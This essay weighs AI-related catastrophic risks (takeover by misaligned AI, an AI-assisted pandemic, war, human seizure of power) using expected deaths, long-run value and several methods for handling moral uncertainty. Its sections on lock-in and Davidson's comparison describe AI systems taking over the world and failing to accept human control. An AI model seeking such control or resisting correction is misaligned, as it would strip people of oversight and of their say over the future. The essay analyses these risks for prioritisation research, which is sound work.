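In a forum reply listed in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb and should be judged by whether it gives good advice more often than other rules would. He also defends a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most bad things that could become permanent would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise be. These would already count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would mean trying to prevent them.

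This disagreement can matter in the running example, where a seizure of power destroys 30 percent of the future's value on average. If a third of seizures become permanent and destroy 90 percent, while the rest do no lasting damage, the probability of an existential catastrophe from this source is about 0.67 percent, and someone who follows Maxipok would take it seriously. If instead every seizure makes the future 30 percent worse, no seizure destroys *most* of humanity's potential, and the source scores zero as an existential risk. The expected loss is 0.6 percent in both cases, so ranking by expected loss avoids having to decide which losses are drastic.

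### How AI could make lock-in last

AI could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and officials. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that everyone else would also lose leverage if nobody needed their work. But a ruler who faces no resistance can still die, change their mind or lose a war. For lock-in to last thousands or millions of years, something has to prevent these events too.

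One possibility is an institution that AI systems enforce. MacAskill takes the idea from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who consider what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would make possible. A government or company that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
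2. Put it in charge of the country, or make every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the system in many places so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution. Two rival countries could also use the method to make a treaty permanent.

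The first step requires a reliable way to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. A dictator who tried this without such a method might lose power to the AI. Progress on alignment could therefore make an AI takeover less likely and a permanent human dictatorship more feasible.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also give a ruler a long life, but it wouldn't let him copy himself.

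Most future minds may be artificial, and a dictatorship that created them could choose their preferences. If its citizens all sincerely loved it, it would not need to spy on them. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Parents might choose their children's values, or believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. Each generation would then inherit the moral mistakes of the one before.

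The last main mechanism is space settlement. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend a star system against a much stronger attacker. If so, whoever claimed a system first could keep it for as long as they liked. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every other galaxy within reach, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. AI systems could make this possible soon after they begin to speed up industry, and the groups that are most powerful then might claim nearly everything.

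A regime wouldn't need all these technologies on its first day. It might be secure for only ten years, but use that time to develop ways of holding on for another twenty, and then use those years to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A seizure of power could therefore have permanent effects even if nobody can yet build a permanent regime.

Events long before superintelligence could also decide the long-term future. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have steered the very long-term future the way they wanted, if the country leads the development of superintelligence and AI systems then uphold institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

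### Would the effects wash out?

Many longtermists doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects over millions of years. Empires fall and religions change, and it is hard to name a decision from 10,000 years ago that predictably made today's world better or worse. The future might go much better or much worse without anyone today being able to influence which.

MacAskill replies that societies won't necessarily keep changing forever just because they always have so far. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, new inventions upset the balance of power and foreign rivals invade. The mechanisms above would remove several of these causes, and new inventions would stop once nothing important was left to invent.

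This makes permanent lock-in possible, but any estimate of its probability is still a guess about technologies that don't exist. An AI system that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to apply it to situations its writers never imagined, and reloading the original would not settle what they would have wanted. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This is a fair objection to calling lock-in permanent, but it makes little difference to a ranking of risks if most of the value at stake comes before then.

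A dictatorship that eventually collapses would destroy less of the future's value than a permanent one. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and a world dictatorship halves the value of each century it lasts. Suppose also that it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, after which the world recovers fully. It would last about 10,000 years on average, or 1 percent of the future, and so destroy 0.5 percent of the future's value. If the probability of such a dictatorship is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.01 percent, the same as the pandemic's. The seizure of power ranks far above the pandemic only if there is a substantial chance that the regime never ends.

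The objection also implies, as MacAskill and Assadi point out, that preventing AI takeover is not a longtermist priority, which people who raise it may not want to accept. If only the end of civilisation has predictable lasting effects, then takeover has almost none, because AI systems would continue civilisation without us. In the running example, the pandemic would rank first at 0.01 percent and the war second at 0.001 percent, with takeover and the seizure of power near zero. Keeping takeover at the top requires believing that the values of whoever controls the future can make a lasting and predictable difference.

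### A human dictator or misaligned AI?

The running example assumes that an AI takeover does three times as much long-run damage as a seizure of power by humans. Tom Davidson ranks AI takeover above coups in overall importance, but he leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a human who took over the world. He sets out this view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough note and is not confident in.

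Davidson begins by observing that the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, but AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor a model far more closely than a parent can a child.

But most AI systems and most people would never take over the world, so we should compare only those that would. A successful AI takeover is strong evidence that the system's training went wrong. Davidson thinks it may mainly show that developers failed to make the system accept human control, in which case its other values could still be fairly good. A person who seizes the world, by contrast, is unusually likely to be narcissistic, ruthless or sadistic. People can also want revenge, while an AI system with strange goals would have no particular reason to torture anyone. Davidson also expects AI systems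 to make fewer disastrous mistakes than human dictators, though a dictator who took their advice could avoid the same mistakes.

Davidson mentions two reasons for doubt. Dictators often behave badly because they fear losing power, and one with total security and endless wealth would have less to fear. Future AI systems will also spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success, and much less on learning to be kind. Such systems might fill the universe with something that has no value for anyone.

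One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that AI systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that people might not recognise the goals of a more complex system. The commenter also thought AI far more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, since almost nobody wants all other people dead, and argued that things could still improve as long as people survive under a dictator.

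Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this, since even Hitler needed millions of people to cooperate. The reader added that a dictator who could replace those people with AI companions that were funnier, more loyal and more attractive might kill more than 95 percent of humanity. The first reader thought most people's desires, including the desire to be feared, depend too much on real humans for that.

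The possibility that a dictatorship might improve is a good reason to expect some dictatorships to do little long-run damage, but a regime that has achieved lock-in almost certainly won't change. How permanent rule by a human compares with permanent rule by misaligned AI depends mainly on the rulers' values, and there is very little evidence about the values of an AI system capable of taking over the world. Davidson's evidence comes from systems that had not tried to take over. It seems reasonable to treat the two as similarly bad until there is better evidence.

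### When a seizure of power ranks first

Treating the two as similarly bad doesn't by itself rank seizures of power first, because many seizures would be local or temporary. A ruler who took over one country and lost it after fifty years might do no long-run damage. The average long-run loss from a seizure is therefore roughly the chance that it leads to permanent world rule multiplied by the damage that such rule would do.

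A seizure has a 2 percent probability, so its expected loss exceeds takeover's 0.9 percent once it destroys more than 45 percent of long-run value on average:

2% × 45% = 0.9%

| Seizures that lead to permanent world rule | Long-run value such rule destroys | Average loss from a seizure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 90% | 30% | 0.6% |
| One in two | 60% | 30% | 0.6% |
| One in two | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |
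| Three in four | 90% | 67.5% | 1.35% |

The first row assumes that a permanent dictator is exactly as bad as misaligned AI, and it still gives the running example's 30 percent. If half of all seizures of power became permanent, rather than a third, the two sources would tie.

Futures worse than extinction could also change the ranking. A future full of suffering has negative value, so it can destroy more than 100 percent of the value we would otherwise expect. Suppose one seizure of power in ten led to a future as bad as the expected one is good, a loss of 200 percent, and the other nine destroyed 30 percent on average. The average loss would be 47 percent, just enough to rank the seizure of power first. A small chance of a sadistic ruler therefore matters a great deal, although a small chance of AI systems that cause vast suffering would raise the expected loss from AI takeover in the same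 way.

Someone more hopeful about AI values could also rank the seizure first without changing its numbers. If misaligned AI systems would still achieve more than 40 percent of the value we would otherwise expect, takeover's expected loss falls below 0.6 percent.

These comparisons all use a 1 percent probability of takeover. At 10 percent, takeover's expected loss is 9 percent of the future's value. A seizure with a 2 percent probability would have a smaller expected loss even if it always destroyed all of that value, so to match takeover it would have to lead to futures far worse than extinction.

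The choice of example also partly explains why the war ranks last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little as AI replaces their work and judgement. Voters and consumers could end up with no real control even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned a coup. Under the categories used here, this is a structural risk. If it had a 1 percent chance of happening and destroyed 60 percent of long-run value, its expected loss would be 0.6 percent of that value, equal to that of the seizure of power and 600 times that of the war.

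## Combining the valuations when unsure which is right

AI takeover ranks first by damage to the long-term future, but the AI-assisted pandemic ranks first by deaths among people alive today. Many people don't know which is the right way to value outcomes. Someone might give 60 percent *credence*, or subjective probability, to the view that only these deaths matter, and 40 percent to the view that the long-term future matters most. This is called moral uncertainty, and it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what each catastrophe would do and how likely it was.

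The two measures to combine are the *death count* (expected deaths among people alive today) and the *lock-in score* (the expected share of long-run value lost, through either extinction or a bad future in which humanity survives).

| Source | Death count | Lock-in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | 80 million | 0.01% |
| AI takeover | 40 million | 0.9% |
| AI-triggered war | 16 million | 0.001% |
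| AI-enabled seizure of power | 1.6 million | 0.6% |

### Acting on the most credible view

The simplest method is to act on the view with the highest credence and ignore the rest. Someone with 60 percent credence in the death count would rank the pandemic first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this method "My Favorite Theory". An advantage is that nobody has to work out how many deaths are as bad as losing a given share of the future.

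But the result depends on how one divides up the views. Suppose a reader has 40 percent credence in the death count and 60 percent in longtermism, and so ranks takeover first. The reader then learns that longtermism comes in two versions. On one, every happy life makes the world better, and on the other, only a life above some minimum level does. If the reader splits the 60 percent equally between them, the death count becomes the favourite, with 40 percent against 30 for each version of longtermism. The pandemic now ranks first, even though the reader is still 60 percent confident that the long-term future matters most.

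The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the method by treating two theories as one if we are certain they will never differ on what we should do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that almost any two versions of a theory will disagree somewhere, so this rule leaves people with a tiny credence in even their favourite theory. Someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of a rival theory would have to follow utilitarianism even if all 98 versions opposed it.

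One can avoid this problem by adding up the credences of all the views that favour each *option* and choosing the option most likely to be right. Both versions of longtermism put takeover first, so takeover wins by 60 to 40 however finely one divides longtermism. This method still ignores how much is at stake on each view. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent called Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. One of her options is fine if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do, and another is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong on either view. The third option seems sensible, but nobody who followed only one of the two views would choose it.

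Ranking takeover first is a little like Susan's third option, because it avoids the larger mistake. By death count, takeover is half as bad as the pandemic, so ranking it first would be a moderate mistake. By the lock-in score, the pandemic is about 1 percent as bad as takeover, so ranking the pandemic first would be a much larger mistake.

### Adding up expected moral value

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat uncertainty about morality in the same way as uncertainty about facts. People lock their bicycles even if they think the chance of theft that day is below 5 percent, because losing the bicycle would be much worse than the bother of turning a key. Similarly, a view with low credence should carry a lot of weight when it implies that a great deal is at stake. For ranking risks, this means calculating:

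combined loss = (credence in view 1 × loss on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × loss on view 2) + …

The difficulty is that the losses need a common unit. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, illustrate this with two populations. One has 4 people with a welfare of 50 each, and the other has 16 people with a welfare of 25 each. If average welfare is what matters, the small population is better by 25. If total welfare matters, the large one is better by 200. With equal credence in the two views, the large population appears to win:

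½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

But nothing in the first view fixes the size of its units. If we multiply all its values by a million, that view still ranks populations the same way, but the small population now ranks higher when we combine the two views. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can compare amounts of value across moral theories. If they are right, this method cannot work.

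There is a natural answer for the death count and longtermism. People who hold these views can agree on how good it is to save someone alive today, and disagree only about whether people who don't yet exist count as well. One life can then serve as the unit on both views. With the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom assumed, the comparison between takeover and the pandemic is:

- **On the death count**, the pandemic is worse by 80 million − 40 million = 40 million lives.
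- **On the longtermist valuation**, takeover is worse by (0.9% − 0.01%) × 10¹⁶ = 89 trillion lives.

The second difference is about two million times as large as the first. Takeover therefore ranks first for anyone whose credence in longtermism is above about 1 in 2 million. At a credence of 1 in 100,000, the seizure of power also ranks above the pandemic, and the top three are in the same order as for a committed longtermist.

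Greaves and Ord show that this happens very generally. They consider someone who divides their credence among the total view, the average view, several person-affecting views and a few others. As the number of possible future people grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while on the other views it stays below some fixed amount. However small the person's credence in the total view, it therefore determines the choice once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering".

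They also check whether this would happen with realistic numbers. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, and the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of its lifetime welfare. The gain on the total view is then 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone who splits their credence between the two views should therefore make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than 1 percent.

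A shorter future gives the death count more influence. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century, as in one of Thorstad's scenarios, humanity can expect only about 40 billion more lives. Under the longtermist valuation, the loss is then 400 million lives for takeover, including people alive today, and 84 million for the pandemic. Takeover ranks first if credence in longtermism is above about 11 percent. The claim that a tiny credence in longtermism decides the ranking therefore depends on the future being long as well as on how one handles moral uncertainty.

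Even when longtermism outweighs the death count, disagreements among longtermists can still matter. On *critical-level* views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some level. Greaves and Ord show that 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level view is equivalent to 50 percent in a single view whose critical level is one fifth as high. Extinction is still a great loss if most future lives would be above this lower level, but if most would be below it, extinction could count as a benefit apart from the deaths of people alive now. The asymmetric views discussed earlier, which Greaves and Ord don't include, can also make the stakes enormous if the future is long.

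### Is it fanatical to follow a small credence?

Many philosophers call this way of deciding *fanatical*, because a view that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what they do. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. This theory could dominate the decisions of someone who had very little credence in it.

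The problem is worse when a theory includes absolute rules. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure that he should lie, but has 1 percent credence in a view that forbids all lying. If breaking an absolute rule is infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is negative infinity, even if his credence in that view is only one in a billion. Doug should presumably also give some credence to an absolute duty to save the ten people. Both options then have an expected value of negative infinity, so the method cannot compare them.

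MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts causes the same problem. For example, there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and that only churchgoers can enter it, and nobody has a wholly satisfactory account of how to handle that chance either. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks only moral uncertainty has this problem, but anyone who uses the method to rank risks still needs some limit on how much tiny credences can count.

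Greaves and Ord defend the result by arguing that following the total view on extinction is more like buying insurance than giving in to *Pascal's mugging*. In that case, a stranger with no weapon claims to have secret powers and promises you any reward you like if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely this is, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing it over positive. Most people think you should keep your wallet, but most people also insure their homes despite the small chance that they will ever claim. Greaves and Ord say that, given the state of the debate, nobody's credence in the total view and its close relatives should be much below 1 percent. The total view's advice about extinction also isn't repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad.

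For any flourishing world, however large, the method also ranks some vast population with lives only just above the critical level as better. This follows from any credence in the total or critical-level views, however low. Greaves and Ord accept that this implication looks much more like Pascal's mugging than their main results do. They also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the method because of the main results.

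The comparison with insurance seems right for someone with 10 percent credence in longtermism and wrong for someone with a credence of one in a million. But even at 10 percent, the ranking is odd, because if the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, the view this person is 90 percent sure of has no influence on the order of takeover, the seizure of power and the pandemic. People who want that view to have some influence need another way of setting the units.

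### Giving each valuation an equal say

One way is to rescale the two measures so that the total loss from all four sources is the same on each. The 80 million expected deaths from the pandemic are 58 percent of all 137.6 million expected deaths, and takeover's 0.9 percent is 60 percent of the total lock-in score of 1.511 percent. With equal credence in the two valuations, a source's combined score is the average of its two shares:

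| Source | Share of death count | Share of lock-in score | Combined, at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 29% | 60% | 44% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 58% | under 1% | 29% |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| AI-triggered war | 12% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Takeover ranks first because it scores high for harm on both measures. Nearly all of the pandemic's score comes from the death count, and nearly all of the seizure of power's score comes from harm to the long-term future. The pandemic ranks first only if credence in the death count is above about 67 percent. Below about 41 percent, it ranks behind both takeover and the seizure of power.

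The ranking now depends on the credences, but also on which sources are listed. Suppose we add the gradual disempowerment described earlier, assuming it kills nobody and has a lock-in score of 0.6 percent. Takeover's share of the total lock-in score falls from 60 to 43 percent, and the credence in the death count needed to rank the pandemic first falls from 67 to 59 percent. Someone with 63 percent credence would then rank the pandemic first instead of takeover, despite learning nothing new about either.

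Other ways of rescaling avoid this by looking beyond the four sources. One could say that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is equally large on both valuations. On the death count, this is the gap between nobody dying and everyone dying. For longtermists, it might be the gap between the best feasible future and a worthless one. In MacAskill's illustration of surviving and flourishing, the future we should expect is worth only 8 percent of the best feasible one. Takeover's expected loss of 0.9 percent of the expected future is then only 0.072 percent of the best. With equal credence, the combined scores are:

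- **Pandemic:** ½ × 1% + ½ × 0.0008% ≈ 0.50%
- **Takeover:** ½ × 0.5% + ½ × 0.072% ≈ 0.29%
- **War:** ½ × 0.2% + ½ × 0.00008% ≈ 0.10%
- **Seizure of power:** ½ × 0.02% + ½ × 0.048% ≈ 0.03%

This is the same order as when ranking by deaths alone. Longtermists who think the best future is vastly better than the one we should expect have less influence here, because all four risks look small to them compared with what humanity could achieve.

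| What the rescaling makes equal | First at equal credence | Credence in the death count above which the pandemic is first |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss from the four sources | Takeover | 67% |
| Variance of the losses across the four sources | Takeover | 63% |
| Everyone dying, and losing the whole expected future | Takeover | 64% |
| Everyone dying, and losing the best feasible future | Pandemic | 12% |

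The variance in the second row measures how far the four losses spread around their average. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance for theories that can't otherwise be compared. But they think many theories are comparable, and the death count and longtermism seem to be, since both can assign the same value to saving a living person. On that approach, rescaling them would be a mistake, and the enormous stakes of longtermism would be a reason to follow it. The case for rescaling is more like the case for giving every citizen one vote regardless of how strongly they feel. It is reasonable to want a moral compromise to give theories equal influence in this way, but none of these calculations shows that this is the right compromise, or which set of outcomes the rescaling should cover.

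### A parliament of moral views

Another approach replaces the formula with an imaginary parliament. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Bostrom (2009) proposed this as a metaphor he thought was roughly right, and Newberry and Ord have developed it.

Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has reason to make concessions to small groups, because any vote against it might decide the outcome. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so there is no risk of ending up with something that almost everyone opposed. (Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but imaginary ones need not.)

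In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of pigs matters but not that of clams, 10 percent that all animals matter, and 20 percent that eating pork is forbidden. Under the theory she thinks most likely, she should choose the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

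A parliament might not find such a compromise when ranking AI risks, for example if 60 delegates count deaths, 40 count the long-term future, and they vote only on which risk to put first. The 60 consider takeover half as important as the pandemic. If everyone votes for their own favourite, the 60 expect a 60 percent chance that the pandemic is put first and a 40 percent chance that takeover is, which gives them 80 percent of what they want on average. Agreeing to put takeover first would give them 50 percent, so they refuse, and the pandemic wins. With the same credences, averaging each risk's share of total loss under the two valuations puts takeover first.

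The minority could do better if there were other decisions to trade. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing does. If she bargains over both questions together, she follows each theory on the question that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk. If she bargains over them separately, she flips a coin each time. The result therefore depends on how she groups her decisions, and settling a lifetime of decisions at once is impractical.

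Parliaments can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a third of the delegates count deaths and a third use the lock-in score. The rest are longtermists who think AI systems would build a civilisation as good as ours, so they rank the seizure of power first, the pandemic second and takeover last. Two thirds of the delegates then rank the pandemic above takeover, two thirds rank takeover above the seizure of power, and two thirds rank the seizure of power above the pandemic. Newberry and Ord accept that such cycles are a major defect, but think they may be nearly unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under factual uncertainty, every method is fanatical, too timid to pursue large gains at small extra risk, or liable to cycles.

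### Bargaining over a budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation more precise using the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. If c is the credence in the death count, the best choice is the one that maximises:

(gain on the death count)ᶜ × (gain on the longtermist valuation)¹⁻ᶜ

Each gain is the improvement over a *disagreement point*, which is what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. Changing the units of either valuation doesn't change the result, so the two valuations don't need a common unit.

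However, the result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Suppose a donor could remove either the whole risk of a pandemic or the whole risk of takeover, and that half the money would remove half of a risk. If the disagreement point gives each side whichever of the two results it likes less, the solution divides the money in proportion to the credences, so equal credence means an even split. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the solution puts more than 99 percent of the money into preventing takeover when credence is equal. This is because spending everything on takeover still gives those who count deaths half of what they could have had, whereas spending everything on the pandemic would give the longtermists almost nothing. Real negotiators can find out what happens if talks break down, but moral views don't really negotiate,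 so there is no fact about which disagreement point is right.

Nash's solution favours splitting money between causes, which many donors already want to do. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it treats splitting a donation 60 to 40 the same as tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum. Few donors who want to split their money would be equally happy with the coin. In 2019, they tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, but the abstract of the later published paper leaves open which approach is better.

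### Splitting a budget by worldview

Charitable donors can divide their money among the views instead of negotiating between them. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours the far future. It seems plausible that 60 percent of the donations should go to global health charities and the rest to projects for the far future. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which representatives of each view receive resources in proportion to the donor's credence in it and then bargain over how to use them.

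Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long used a looser form of this idea, which it calls *worldview diversification*. It puts significant resources behind the best causes according to each worldview it finds highly plausible. Its former chief executive explained in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) that it does this because many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions, such as how much chickens matter compared with humans. Diversifying also has a practical benefit, because the returns on spending would fall quickly if a funder that size put everything into one area. A newsletter by Klemin, sent after the name change, lists worldview diversification among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking".

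With equal credence in the death count and longtermism, half the budget would go to the pandemic at first and half to takeover. The seizure of power would initially get nothing, although it has 20 percent of the combined score in the rescaled ranking. It would start to get money as the best projects on takeover ran out, because longtermists consider it two thirds as important as takeover. Fixed shares can also be wasteful. In an update on how it divides its money, Open Philanthropy suggested treating worldviews as agents that could make deals, so that a worldview gets more money when it has unusually good opportunities. For example, the takeover half of the budget could borrow from the pandemic half in a year with exceptional projects on takeover, and repay the money later.

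The think tank Rethink Priorities built an online moral parliament that lets people compare these methods (Shiller 2024, *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*). Its makers chose delegates roughly in line with a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, so about two thirds were utilitarians. They then had the parliament divide money among nine hypothetical projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. Following the favourite theory sent the money to preventing catastrophes. Maximising expected value split it between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and approval voting spread it across all three areas, as did a "moral marketplace" in which each worldview spends its own share.

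The tool also includes a project to raise public awareness of existential threats. Multiplying its benefits by ten made it a favourite under expected value and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Under a worldview that counts only people alive today, the score of such a project doesn't depend on how valuable the future is, so its ranking changes less readily under a method that needs broad support. Rethink Priorities chose the default benefit sizes partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the methods differ than of which projects to fund.

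## Moving from the size of a risk to the priority of acting on it

Someone deciding how to spend an extra $1 billion needs to know how much of each expected loss the money would prevent. The risk with the largest expected loss is not always the best one to spend it on, because money may barely reduce that risk.

The priority of acting on a risk therefore also depends on its *tractability* (how much of the risk a given amount of extra effort would remove) and its *neglectedness* (how little effort already goes into reducing it). The two are related because people tend to do the cheapest and most promising work first, so extra money usually achieves more where people have spent little.

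Suppose $1 billion would cut either the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic by 5 percent of its current level or the risk of AI takeover by 1 percent of its level:

| | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Improvement in the lock-in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | 5% | 4 million | 0.0005 percentage points |
| AI takeover | 1% | 400,000 | 0.009 percentage points |

Measured by the death count, the money does ten times as much good when spent on pandemics as on takeover. Measured by the lock-in score, it does 18 times as much good when spent on takeover, even though pandemic work is five times as tractable. Pandemic work would have to be 90 times as tractable as takeover work to do as much good by the lock-in score, whereas takeover work would have to be only twice as tractable as pandemic work to do as much good by the death count. Differences in tractability therefore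 matter much more to someone who counts deaths.

They can also matter to someone who is unsure how to value outcomes. If both valuations get equal weight and the four sources' total loss is the same on each, takeover accounts for 44 percent of the combined loss and the pandemic for 29 percent. Removing 1 percent of the takeover loss does less good than removing 5 percent of the pandemic loss, so this person should consider takeover the worse risk but give the money to pandemic work.

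The answer can change as the money is spent. If each further $1 billion removes half as much pandemic risk as the one before, the first four billion save 4 million, 2 million, 1 million and 500,000 lives. The fifth would save only 250,000, so someone who counts deaths should spend it on takeover risk instead.

### What it costs to save someone alive today

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, tested whether reducing existential risks would be a priority for someone who cares only about people alive now. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he compares the cost of saving a life by different means:

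| Work on | Main assumptions | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk that everyone dies | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | About $2.5 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk that everyone dies | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk that 5 billion people die | $1,250 |
| Global health | Estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell | $4,500 |

Work on AI looks twelve times as cost-effective as work on global health, but Lifland considers the two roughly equal because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also cites a very rough estimate that improving the lives of farmed animals can prevent as much harm as one human death for $450. He concludes that the case for *strongly* prioritising existential risks may depend on caring about future people.

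The pandemic figure shows how heavily these numbers depend on assumptions. Lifland starts from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, discussed earlier, which gives about $104,000 per life saved. He then divides this by roughly 100, because the original estimate was deliberately cautious and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Without that adjustment, saving a life through pandemic work would cost 23 times as much as through global health.

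The nuclear figure combines the 40 percent probability of a nuclear war of any size with the 5 billion deaths from a full-scale one. Using Toby Ord's estimate of 5 percent for a full-scale war raises the cost to $10,000. Lifland also says he assumes nuclear risk is as tractable as pandemic risk, but he treats it as ten times as expensive to reduce.

The running example's numbers for AI are much less favourable than Lifland's. If takeover has a 1 percent probability and kills half of humanity, $3 billion saves 400,000 lives in expectation, at $7,500 each. One reader of Lifland's post commented that many people alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe later this century. If half of the people alive today did, the cost per life saved would double.

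Counting the benefits people would lose in a takeover would help the case for AI work only modestly, because it also raises the value of saving lives through global health. If good AI gives everyone now alive 1,400 more years, as assumed earlier, removing 1 percent of takeover risk for $3 billion costs about $2.70 per year of life. But a child saved by a malaria net would also receive those 1,400 years, so global health costs about $3.20 per year of life. Takeover work is then slightly cheaper than global health, whereas without these benefits it is 1.7 times as expensive.

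### Does the case need longtermism?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks long-termist philosophy rarely matters in practice. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he points out that misaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within decades, and he considers that reason enough to work on the problem. In his view, arguments about descendants in the year 30,000 only add premises that people can reject.

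Alexander accepts that the two approaches could differ in principle. Suppose someone could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 percent chance that a nuclear war kills all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people alive now, but a longtermist should prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that such choices come up. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through global health charities would cost about $30 million, and he thinks the same money could probably reduce the chance of extinction by much more than one in a million.

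Lifland replies that this is far from obvious. Spending $30 million to reduce risk by one in a million is the same rate as spending $3 billion to reduce it by one in 10,000. A proposed fund for reducing existential risk aimed to achieve a one-in-10,000 reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion, though this was a target rather than evidence of what money can buy. Alexander's supposedly poor deal is therefore only three times as expensive as the top of that range.

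Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who is sceptical of total utilitarianism, argues in *Post 45* (2022) that working on these risks is justified if AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and biological risks have at least a 0.1 percent chance. His own estimate for AI is 10 to 20 percent.

Nanda doesn't calculate how much anyone can reduce either risk. Under Lifland's assumptions about tractability, if AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, work to reduce that risk costs $3,750 per life saved, slightly less than global health work. For a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from biological risks, the cost is about $31,000 per life. Nanda's minimum for AI is therefore just high enough for the work to compete with global health, but his minimum for biology is too low unless the work is more tractable than assumed or also prevents many deaths in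 smaller pandemics. The case for prioritizing AI is much stronger for someone who shares Nanda's actual estimate of the risk.

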